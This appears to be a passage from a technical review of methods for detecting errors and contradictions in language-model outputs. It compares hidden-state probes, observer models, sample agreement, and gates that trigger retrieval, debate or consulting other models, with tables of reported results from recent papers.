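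Another approach is to trace where a probe's score comes from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues replaced part of each layer with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they identified the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the model's next token. They then removed either the features in only one group or those in both. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

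| Removed features | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that feed only the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The researchers interpret this as a separation between how a model represents a concept and how it produces text. The separation is fairly clear for toxicity but much weaker for truth, because removing the shared features cut the truth score by 93%, while removing the features specific to the probe cut it by only 29%. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features specific to the truth probe changed neither the score nor the next token, so the method did not find what produced the score in that model.

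Some of the separation follows from how the groups were chosen, because features picked for affecting the next token but not the probe should change the token but not the probe's score. The test also covers only one token, and a feature that doesn't change that token could still affect a claim two sentences later, where a contradiction might appear.

One of the truth probe's most informative features for detecting falsehood was active on names of cities and countries. The dataset's false statements include "The Capital of France is Berlin", and Palit and colleagues interpret the feature as sensitive to mismatched places. But a feature that responds to place names in general does not identify a mismatch by itself, and a probe that relies on it may fail on subjects without place names.

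### Closed models and observer models

All these methods need access to hidden states, but companies that offer a model only as an online service normally provide just text and sometimes token probabilities. An observer probe avoids this problem by using the hidden states of a separate open model run on the text. In the ContraTales test, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the endings and Gemma 2 9B processed them.

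An observer probe reveals nothing specific about the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, because the observer's own hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it receives. If two different models write the same sentence after the same story, the observer gives both the same score. By the definition used here, an observer probe is therefore a surface comparison, even though it reads hidden states. An entailment model works similarly, since it also applies a classifier to the internal vectors of a model that has processed both texts. The main difference is that training an observer probe usually changes only the final classifier and leaves the observer's weights unchanged.

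Running a decoder model on its own output, with the complete original prompt, reproduces the hidden states it had while writing, apart from rounding, because the model attends only to earlier tokens. If part of the prompt or the reasoning chain is missing, the states will differ. Running a different model on the text loses the influence of the first model's weights, including the facts it stores and the mistakes it tends to make.

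How much an observer needs access to the model that wrote a text depends on what it is trying to detect. Whether two texts conflict does not depend on who wrote them, so an observer that reads well can judge this from the texts alone. The truth of a statement does not depend on the writer either, but the observer can only draw on its own stored facts, as with the verifier of Tan and colleagues. However, how likely a particular model is to give a different answer next time depends on that model. If one model answers "1932" in every sample and another in only half of them, an observer that reads a single "1932" from each cannot tell them apart.

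## Whether hidden states reveal more than the text does

The case for looking inside a model, instead of comparing what it writes, rests on four premises:

1. Hidden states carry a signal of error or conflict.
2. The text does not carry that signal.
3. A probe can read the signal on questions it has not trained on.
4. The signal reflects the error or conflict itself, not something that goes with it, such as a hard question.

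The argument that hidden states reveal more than the text depends on all four conditions. If the text carries the same signal, a good reader of the text can replace the probe. If the signal reflects only question difficulty, the probe will flag hard questions whether or not the model's answers to them contradict each other.

### Why reasoning might be mainly latent

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study a model's hidden states and treat its written chain of thought as a partial report of them. This view makes the first two premises attractive. Models solve more problems when they reason before answering, and Wang separates three possible causes: the content of the written steps, the sequence of hidden states that holds the model's intermediate commitments, and the extra computation that longer outputs allow.

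Three kinds of evidence support this position. Written chains of thought often leave out what influenced the answer. Probes can sometimes predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant steps. Researchers have also improved models' reasoning by changing a few internal features, without asking the models to write out their reasoning. Wang gives these interventions the most weight and treats results from probes alone as only suggestive.

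Wang's experiments compare the three causes using the same amount of computation for each. On GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school mathematics problems, methods that changed hidden states beat methods that changed the written steps or added computation. Models also scored 4.9 points higher when Wang kept the relevant hidden states and corrupted the text than when Wang kept the text and removed those states. On HotpotQA, where the solution included a written search plan, the same comparison favoured the text by 1.9 points. On 500 harder problems from the MATH dataset, adding computation worked best. Wang therefore claims only that hidden states are the default explanation, and allows for exceptions.

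Even if Wang is right, the second premise does not follow. A reader can see that "12 × 10 = 110" is wrong whether or not that line helped to produce the final answer. Similarly, two answers contradict each other because of what they claim, regardless of how the model arrived at them.

### A probe that predicts wrong answers

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) provides the clearest support for the first premise. Yuan, Su and colleagues gave nine models mathematics problems and used 100 problems to train a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each reasoning chain, whether the final answer was wrong. The table compares the probe with other detectors for Qwen2.5 3B on 200 further problems.

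| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.721 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.718 |
| Log-probability of the output | 0.676 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.674 |

The probe was also cheap, since it needs one pass through the model and no extra samples. Results for the other models varied widely.

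| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validation on the training problems | AUROC, 200 separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 0.762 | Not given |
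| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 0.956 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 0.977 | Not given |

Cross-validation trains the probe on four fifths of the problems, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every problem has been used for testing. The researchers picked the layer with the best cross-validation score, so that score is somewhat inflated. For the smallest model, it was 0.19 higher than the score on separate problems. The highest figure in the table, 0.977 for the 72-billion-parameter model, is a cross-validation score with the same bias.

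Another reason for doubt is that the largest Qwen model solved fewer problems than the smallest, which is odd for models of one family, possibly because some of its answers were cut off or badly formatted and so counted as wrong. A probe at the last token could recognise an unfinished text without detecting any mistake in the mathematics. Yuan and colleagues instead explain the uneven AUROCs by a trade-off between a model's ability and how easily a probe can separate its errors from its correct answers.

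At the end of the first reasoning step, the probe for Qwen2.5 3B already had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors and conceals them. Its confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. But those ratings had an AUROC of 0.674, so they carried some information about errors. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the model did not have when it rated itself.

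The full chain has two inconsistent AUROCs, 0.953 in the comparison of detectors and 0.800 in the table that covers different parts of the chain, which uses only 89 chains. The claim that the first step captures 98% of full-chain performance relies on the 0.800 figure, and the share would fall to 83% with 0.953. A probe at 0.800 would do no better than agreement among five samples, although the two scores come from different sets of problems. The 95% confidence interval for the first step runs from 0.634 to 0.840, so its advantage over the text classifier could be much smaller than it looks.

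### What a reader could find in the text

The text classifier in this comparison used TF-IDF, which counts words, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection, and ignores their order, so it could not follow an argument. It also had only the text of the first step, while the hidden state at the same point had received information about the problem through attention. "So x = 5" may be correct for one equation and wrong for another, and word counts from that step aren't enough to determine which. The score of 0.590 therefore reflects a weak classifier and doesn't show that the text lacked the signal.

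In one sense the text cannot lack it. For a fixed model, the hidden state h is a function of the prompt x and the output y so far, apart from rounding. Once someone knows x and y, adding h does not change the probability of an error:

P(error | x, y, h) = P(error | x, y)

This equation describes an ideal reader who could repeat the model's computation, so the second premise can only mean that practical readers miss something. That claim is most plausible for facts about the model itself, such as what it will write next, because an outside reader does not know the model's weights.

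Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with a much stronger reader and much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They cut reasoning chains off at various points and tried to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. They used three methods:

- A probe read the hidden states so far and averaged them with learned weights. Ordinary linear probes on a single token were near chance.
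- Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial chain and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, whereas Gemini caught up only later in the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions need several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved as the chain went on. The researchers measured the mismatch as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, this was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

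So hidden states can reveal a model's choice well before the chain states it, mainly when the question is easy. But the test put Gemini, which read the chain, at a disadvantage. Gemini could answer "N/A" if the chain was insufficient, an option meant to discourage it from working out the answer itself. On a recall question, it could probably have predicted the model's choice from the question alone. Boppana and colleagues therefore measured only what the chain had disclosed, which is less than a good reader could infer.

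Forced answering needs no access to hidden states. Anyone who can insert text into the chain can stop the model and ask for its answer. This method succeeded early, so much of the information in the hidden states was available through one more request.

### How much hidden states add to the outputs

A fairer test gives the detector everything else it could use before adding hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built a baseline from five blocks of information:

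- the selected answer, or the identifiers in the response
- surface features such as length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, agreement among samples and, on one task, stated confidence
- the prompt

A separate classifier scored each block, and a second-level classifier combined the scores. The researchers then added the score of a hidden-state probe as a sixth input. If S* is the baseline and H the probe, the gain is

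Δ = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

One task was to recall identifiers from public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier recall | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
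| Identifier recall | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were clearly above zero. When used alone, the probe was much stronger on identifier recall than on multiple choice, but it added far less on identifier recall.

A strong probe may add little because it repeats what the baseline already provides. Suppose two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores. If the scores are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, the best combination reaches 0.88. If they have a correlation of 0.9 within each group, it reaches only 0.81. The baseline may also leave little room for improvement. On identifier recall, Qwen's baseline was 0.0111 short of perfect, so no probe could have added more than that.

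The baseline was this good partly because the same identifiers appeared in training and test data. A classifier that saw only the identifiers scored 0.983 for Qwen, and it may have memorised which ones were invented. When Li, Ma and Wang divided the identifiers into five blocks and used each in turn as the test set, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285. This version also changed the labels and hidden states, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Still, the gain on the main version was probably tiny because of the task more than because of the hidden states.

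In the multiple-choice results, the apparent value of a probe depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Removing token probabilities and agreement among samples lowered Qwen's baseline to 0.568 and raised the gain from the probe from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the final detector got worse. Yuan and colleagues' probe beat their text classifier by a comparable margin, 0.197, in a test that also left out token probabilities and repeated samples.

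Adding Llama's full response to the text baseline also reduced the gain, from 0.060 to 0.039. The main baseline contained only the text of the selected option, but Llama usually explained its choice, and its median response was 886 characters. The text features were again TF-IDF word counts, so using a language model to interpret the explanations might have reduced the gain further. Token probabilities, however, come from the model's last hidden state, so a detector that receives only text would have to do without them or draw more samples.

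### Questions the probe has not trained on

There is good evidence that probes work on new questions when those questions resemble the training set. Yuan and colleagues reached 0.956 on separate problems for one model, but they trained and tested only on mathematics. In earlier studies, error probes transferred mainly between tasks that needed similar skills. Boppana and colleagues report better transfer for a different target, the model's answer choice. Probes they trained on MMLU-Redux worked on GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

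The *OpenHalDet* benchmark of Li and colleagues gives a wider comparison, though it trains and tests probes on different questions from the same dataset. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. For each kind of detector, it gives the best detector's score, followed by the average for that kind in brackets.

| Model | Text only | Token probabilities | Hidden states or other internals |
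|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 (0.66) | 0.68 (0.66) | 0.75 (0.66) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 (0.68) | 0.73 (0.68) | 0.78 (0.69) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 (0.61) | 0.72 (0.65) | 0.76 (0.65) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 (0.62) | 0.71 (0.65) | 0.76 (0.66) |

The best internal detector beat the best detector of any other kind by 0.04 to 0.06, but the average internal detector was barely better than one that used token probabilities. In a smaller test on Llama 3.3 70B, an internal detector came first on all seven datasets. Its lead was 0.13 on SQuAD but less than 0.02 on three of the others.

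Part of the lead comes from labels. SAPLMA, the best detector for both 8-billion-parameter models, was trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, and no text detector had such labels. One of the other detectors prompted the model to classify its own answer as true or false, but the benchmark did not test a separate language model as judge. The benchmark also used the test data to choose whether a high score should mean a right or a wrong answer, which raises the scores of detectors that are near chance.

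A few dozen labelled examples may not always be enough to train a classifier on hidden states. The benchmark's cost measurements used at most 100 questions from each of four datasets, about 60 of them for training. In this test, SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.79 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares samples with BERTScore. These figures are very noisy because each dataset had only about 20 test questions. Yuan and colleagues, however, report 0.956 after training on only 20 problems.

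Speed is a more dependable advantage of hidden states. SAPLMA took about 5 seconds to process up to 100 questions, while SelfCheckGPT took about 440 seconds, mostly because it needs five extra answers to each question.

### Error or difficulty

A model fails more often on hard problems, so a probe can predict errors by recognising difficulty. This would explain why, for Qwen2.5 3B, right and wrong chains differed most in probe score at the first step, when the model had written little that could be wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference grew from 0.11 to 0.38 along the chain, which fits a signal that builds up as mistakes occur. A probe on the problem alone, before the first step, would show how much of the early signal comes from difficulty, but Yuan and colleagues do not report one.

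The researchers did control for difficulty on complete chains. Each model wrote five chains for each of 50 problems, and the researchers compared right and wrong chains for the same problem, using only problems that had both. Cohen's d is the difference between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are roughly normal and the standard deviation is taken across individual chains, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives this AUROC.

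| Model | Usable problems | Mean score, right chains | Mean score, wrong chains | d | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for d, but its table gives 0.13 to 0.69. For the distilled DeepSeek model, d was −0.30, so wrong chains scored slightly lower than right ones, though not significantly. In three of the five models, the probes seem to detect something besides difficulty. But if the conversion from d to AUROC is roughly right, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 3B falls from 0.95 across problems to about 0.65 within a problem, which would mean that most of the probe's success comes from telling problems apart.

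One of the paper's four interventions supports this interpretation. The researchers sampled several chains per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table shows the share of problems solved when choosing from 12 chains.

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Lowest error score | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.75 |
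| A right chain whenever there is one | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Yuan and colleagues count this failure as evidence that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But choosing among finished chains only requires the signal to be diagnostic. Given one right and one wrong chain for the same problem, the probe picks the right one with a probability equal to its AUROC within that problem. If that AUROC were 0.95, selection should have come close to the best possible result. The poor result suggests that the probe is weak at telling right chains from wrong ones for the same problem.

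The other three interventions tried to change what the model wrote:

- **Steering.** The researchers weakened or reversed the component of the hidden state that lies along the probe's error direction. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 7-billion one. The strongest setting cost the smaller model 6 points.
- **Self-correction.** Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by 1 point, so even a perfect detector would have achieved almost nothing here.
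- **Patching.** The researchers blended hidden states from a right chain into a new attempt at the same problem. With equal shares of both, accuracy fell from 65% to 0% for the smaller model and from 33% to 7% for the larger one.

The patching result is weak evidence about the error signal's causal role, because the two chains contain different text at the same position, and mixing their states may disrupt the model's computation whatever the signal does. In the same experiment, subtracting only the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages match 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the gain may be only two problems. The experiments show that these methods didn't repair the reasoning, but they don't rule out a causal role for the signal.

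The results from Yuan and colleagues also do not contradict Wang's. Wang found that changing hidden states helped on school mathematics, but that extra computation worked best on the MATH benchmark. Yuan and colleagues used MATH problems, and the most successful method, majority voting, also relied on extra computation.

### From errors to contradictions

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Li, Ma and Wang trained a probe on contradictions. Yuan and colleagues labelled each chain of reasoning only by whether its final answer was right. A chain that reaches 12 × 15 = 180 through two mistakes that cancel would count as right, although its steps contradict those of a sound chain for the same product, so even a probe that predicted these labels perfectly would miss the contradiction.

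Neither team compared its probe with a strong language model that read the same text. Boppana and colleagues did make that comparison, on the largest models in these studies, but they tested how well each method predicted the model's final choice. Both of their models have public weights, so the comparison does not cover closed commercial models.

A direct test would compare a hidden-state probe with a language-model judge on pairs of answers to the same question, with the judge reading the question and both answers. Pairs in which both answers are wrong would be the most useful, because an accurate error probe would give both answers high scores whether they made the same mistake or contradicted each other.

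## Systems that search, debate, retry or discard when outputs disagree

Which detector works best also depends on what the system does with the result, such as starting a search, a debate or a new attempt. A lower threshold catches more contradictions but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious missed contradictions and false alarms are, and on how common contradictions are.

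### From a score to an action

Suppose a system checks 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 50 of those pairs the two answers contradict each other. Its detector catches 80% of the contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs.

| | Contradiction | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are right. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs were contradictions, the same detector would raise 240 alarms, and two thirds would be right.

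Whether this gate is worth using depends on the loss from a false alarm, F, and the loss from a missed contradiction, M. If acting on a real contradiction fixes it, the gate's total loss is 95F + 10M, compared with 50M for never acting and 950F for acting on every pair. The gate is therefore better than never acting if M is more than about 2.4 times F, and better than always acting if M is less than 85.5 times F.

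The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single pair. If p is the probability that the pair is a contradiction, acting has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a contradiction is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act whenever p, the probability of a contradiction, exceeds 0.1. This threshold is right only if p is calibrated, so that one in ten pairs with a score of 0.1 are contradictions. Cosine similarity isn't a probability, and an entailment model trained on data with many contradictions may overestimate p where contradictions are rare.

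Acting on a detected contradiction often fails to fix it. A search can return a misleading page, and a model can abandon a correct answer during a debate. Correctly detecting a contradiction may therefore bring no benefit, and a false alarm can lead to a wrong answer as well as wasted computation.

### Deciding when to search

A model that looks up documents before answering makes fewer mistakes on facts it never learned, but searching takes time and irrelevant documents can mislead it. *Adaptive retrieval* means searching only when the model seems to need it. An early system, IRCoT, searched after every step of reasoning. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, sort later systems by the signal that triggers a search:

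- **Token probabilities.** FLARE searches when the model produces a token with low probability.
- **Agreement between outputs.** Rowen searches when answers disagree.
- **Internal states.** SeaKR searches when the model's internal states indicate uncertainty.
- **The model's own request.** Self-RAG trains the model to write a special marker when it needs a search, and Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach it when to search and what for.

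Rowen compares a model's answers in English and Chinese, or the answers of different models, so it can't detect a mistake that the compared answers share. SeaKR measures the model's uncertainty and doesn't need disagreement in the text, but it may miss a mistake when the model is firmly wrong. It also prefers retrieved passages that make the model more certain, though such a passage isn't necessarily true.

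Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared eight purpose-built methods, including three versions of Rowen, with 27 general uncertainty scores. All used Llama 3.1 8B and the same keyword search over Wikipedia, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives results for Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and HotpotQA, where questions need several. AUROC measures how well each method's score predicted whether the model would answer wrongly without a search.

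| Method | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, HotpotQA | Model calls per question | AUROC, Natural Questions | AUROC, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 28.6% | 1.0 | – | – |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 41.0% | 1.0 | – | – |
| Rowen, two languages | 49.4% | 35.4% | 29.5–31.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 42.4% | 9.9–14.6 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DRAGIN (token probabilities) | 48.0% | 43.0% | 4.5–5.1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
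| Average token entropy | 49.8% | 41.0% | 1.9–2.0 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap between samples | 51.2% | 41.0% | 1.6–2.0 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Rowen called the model about 30 times per question and did no better than searching every time. SeaKR predicted the model's errors well on questions that need one fact (AUROC 0.78 on TriviaQA) but poorly on questions that need several (0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA). On Natural Questions, it had the highest AUROC in the table but the lowest accuracy, even below never searching, so predicting errors well does not guarantee a more accurate system. The purpose-built methods also use their own prompts and settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading internal states.

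The call counts reported for word overlap look too low. The 1.6 calls per question on Natural Questions consist of one model call plus 0.58 searches, so the count seems to leave out the extra samples needed to compute the score. Average token entropy needs only one answer, so its low call count is more believable.

### An experiment that changes little but the detector

Comparing the 27 uncertainty scores is close to a controlled test, because they all use the same model, prompt and search engine. But each score has its own classifier to turn it into a decision, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the best of several. The next table gives the range for the five scores they examined in most detail, which they had picked for their good results.

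| Dataset | Correct, never search | Correct, always search | Correct, five scores | AUROC, five scores | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8–51.2% | 0.60–0.63 | 0.58–0.88 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2–31.8% | 0.57–0.74 | 0.95–1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.0–65.0% | 0.71–0.74 | 0.22–0.30 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6–38.4% | 0.62–0.68 | 0.93–0.98 |
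| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0–41.4% | 0.67–0.70 | 0.90–0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0–10.2% | 0.59–0.67 | 0.99–1.00 |

Changing the detector changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, or seven questions out of 500. On SQuAD, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, but accuracy differed by only 0.6 points because the gates ran a search for nearly every question, whatever the score. The gates skipped the search often enough for the choice of detector to matter much only on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

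On MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts, the model answered only about one in ten correctly without a search, so a gate that detects missing knowledge should trigger a search almost every time. The gates did, but a single search didn't help. Such a gate should instead predict whether searching will improve the answer, and uncertainty is only a rough guide to that.

Among the 27 scores, those based on internal states generally ranked lower on accuracy and AUROC but triggered fewer searches. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret the fewer searches as overconfidence. Moving a trained gate to another dataset usually lowered accuracy by less than 4%, though the gates then tended to search more often. These results come from one small, old model, and the experiment tests triggers for missing knowledge, not for contradictions.

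### When one decision follows another

An agent, a model that plans and uses tools over many steps, has to make such decisions repeatedly. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that confidence can be well calibrated at each step, so that steps with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and still be of little use for predicting whether the whole task will succeed. For example, if a task has two steps that each succeed 80% of the time and fail independently, both succeed 64% of the time. Both succeed 80% of the time if the steps always fail together, and 60% if they never do.

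The researchers tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. A threshold that works for early searches may therefore be wrong for later ones. Lin and colleagues argue that a gate should estimate whether intervening now would change the outcome. The gates on MuSiQue failed to do this.

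### Debating every case or only the uncertain ones

In a debate, models argue for different answers before one of them, or a separate judge, decides. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) tested debate on 2,407 pairs of passages from student essays. The task was to decide whether the first passage supports the second, attacks it, or does neither.

A manager model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned a probability to each of the three labels. Two copies of the same model then argued for the two most probable labels over two rounds, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the debate. The gated version skipped the debate and accepted the manager's label if that label's probability exceeded a threshold. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

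| Threshold | Pairs debated | Improved | Worsened | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | – | – | 0.562 |
| 0.60 | 286 (12%) | Not given | Not given | 0.583 |
| 0.70 | 332 (14%) | 84 | 48 | 0.585 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 (48%) | Not given | Not given | 0.571 |
| Debate every pair | 2,407 (100%) | 249 | 236 | 0.561 |

Debating every pair produced a net gain of only 13 correct predictions and left the macro F1 almost unchanged. If the counts come from the same debates, debate improved 165 predictions and worsened 188 among the 2,075 pairs above the 0.70 threshold, so it was slightly harmful where the manager was already fairly sure.

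The gain from gating is uncertain because Baba and Chudziak seem to have chosen the threshold on the same pairs they used for testing, although chance alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 84 to 48. The gated debate scored only 0.007 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro without any debate (0.578), and they did not test this difference for significance. Some of the improvement may also come from passing difficult pairs to a larger model. Sending the same 332 pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro without a debate would show how much the arguments contribute.

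This gate uses only the manager model's estimate of its own certainty, made before any debate starts. It therefore does not detect disagreement, and it misses every mistake the manager makes confidently.

LASE, described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), has a similar blind spot, although it uses the model's token probabilities instead of a stated estimate. A leading model answers first. If the probability is too low or the entropy too high at any token in the answer, the system consults other models one at a time, first to challenge the answer and then to support the leader. It stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the test.

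The case for such gates rests partly on a result by Choi and co-authors. If all the models start from similar beliefs and influence one another equally, debate spreads their opinions around but does not, on average, make the right one more likely. Debate can help when one model contributes something the others lack. Yoa and colleagues derive a lower bound for the gain in accuracy over the leader alone:

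gain ≥ P(uncertain) · ρ · δ

Here ρ is the chance that a consulted model offers a correct starting point, and δ is how much such a response raises the leader's chance of being right. With ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.3 and a leader that is uncertain on 20% of questions, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting the models does no harm on average when none of them offers a correct starting point. This assumption needs testing, because 48 predictions got worse in the gated essay experiment.

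### Calling other models when an answer changes

Another trigger compares two answers from the same reasoning chain. DIA, the method in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026), records an intermediate answer at a point where the model seems confident and compares it with the final answer. If they match, DIA returns that answer. If they differ, it sends the question to three other models without showing them either answer. If at least two of the three agree on a new answer, DIA returns it. Otherwise, it returns whichever of the original answers has more support.

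The models could instead have judged between the two answers, but Shen and Yao found that such judgments strongly favor the final one. Detecting a disagreement is of little use when the next step has such a strong bias. When Qwen3 8B chose between its own intermediate and final answers, it picked the final one more than 95% of the time. Where only the intermediate answer was right, it chose that answer in 0% of cases on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and in 6.7% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Three outside models that read both complete chains also preferred the final answer in over 90% of cases.

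Asking several models helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Let p be the models' average accuracy and κ the share of their wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The right answer's expected lead is

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Let p be the probability that a vote is correct, and let Δ be p minus the probability of the most common wrong answer. If p is 0.4 and every wrong vote goes to the same answer, Δ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and adding more independent votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If only half the wrong votes go to that answer, Δ is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and adding more votes makes the right answer more likely to win.

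DIA called the other models on about 17% of questions. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks and token use as a multiple of what the base model uses alone. In the full debate, four models answer every question, read one another's responses, revise their answers once and vote.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3 8B, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 70.8% | 1.00 | 72.5% | 1.00 |
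| Full debate on every question | 72.6% | 3.80 | 74.0% | 3.73 |
| DIA | 73.8% | 2.68 | 75.0% | 2.62 |

DIA beat the base model in 12 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and both exceptions were on mathematics problems that the base model already solved almost perfectly. It uses fewer tokens than a full debate but more than two and a half times as many as the base model.

The helpers included Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so their ability may explain much of the gain. When Shen and Yao replaced them with three more copies of Qwen3 8B, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 54.7% to 24.5% on MuSiQue, but only from 55.8% to 51.2% on MuSR. This swap changed both the variety and the strength of the helpers. With an 80-billion-parameter base model, the original helpers still raised accuracy by 2.5 points on MuSR and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, so they seem to help even a larger model.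 A more direct test would ask only one of the helpers about the disputed questions.

DIA cannot detect a mistake that appears in the intermediate answer and remains in the final one. In another experiment in the paper, Qwen3 8B answered MuSR questions without reasoning. It got 42% of them wrong, and 62% of those errors reappeared unchanged after full reasoning. These repeated errors affected 26% of all questions, compared with a total error rate of 40%. If DIA's intermediate answers behaved like these immediate ones, its trigger would miss about two thirds of the errors on MuSR. It would also miss self-consistent errors, which no gate based on a model's own disagreement can catch.

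### Deleting a dissenting document by mistake

Systems with search or memory often remove near-duplicates so that one fact doesn't fill the whole prompt. If they measure duplication by similarity, they may remove one side of a contradiction before any detector can check for it. Frias's two opposite drug instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so a filter that keeps only one of any two documents scoring above 0.95 would delete one of them. This is an inference, since Frias tested a guard for rewritten text and not a document filter.

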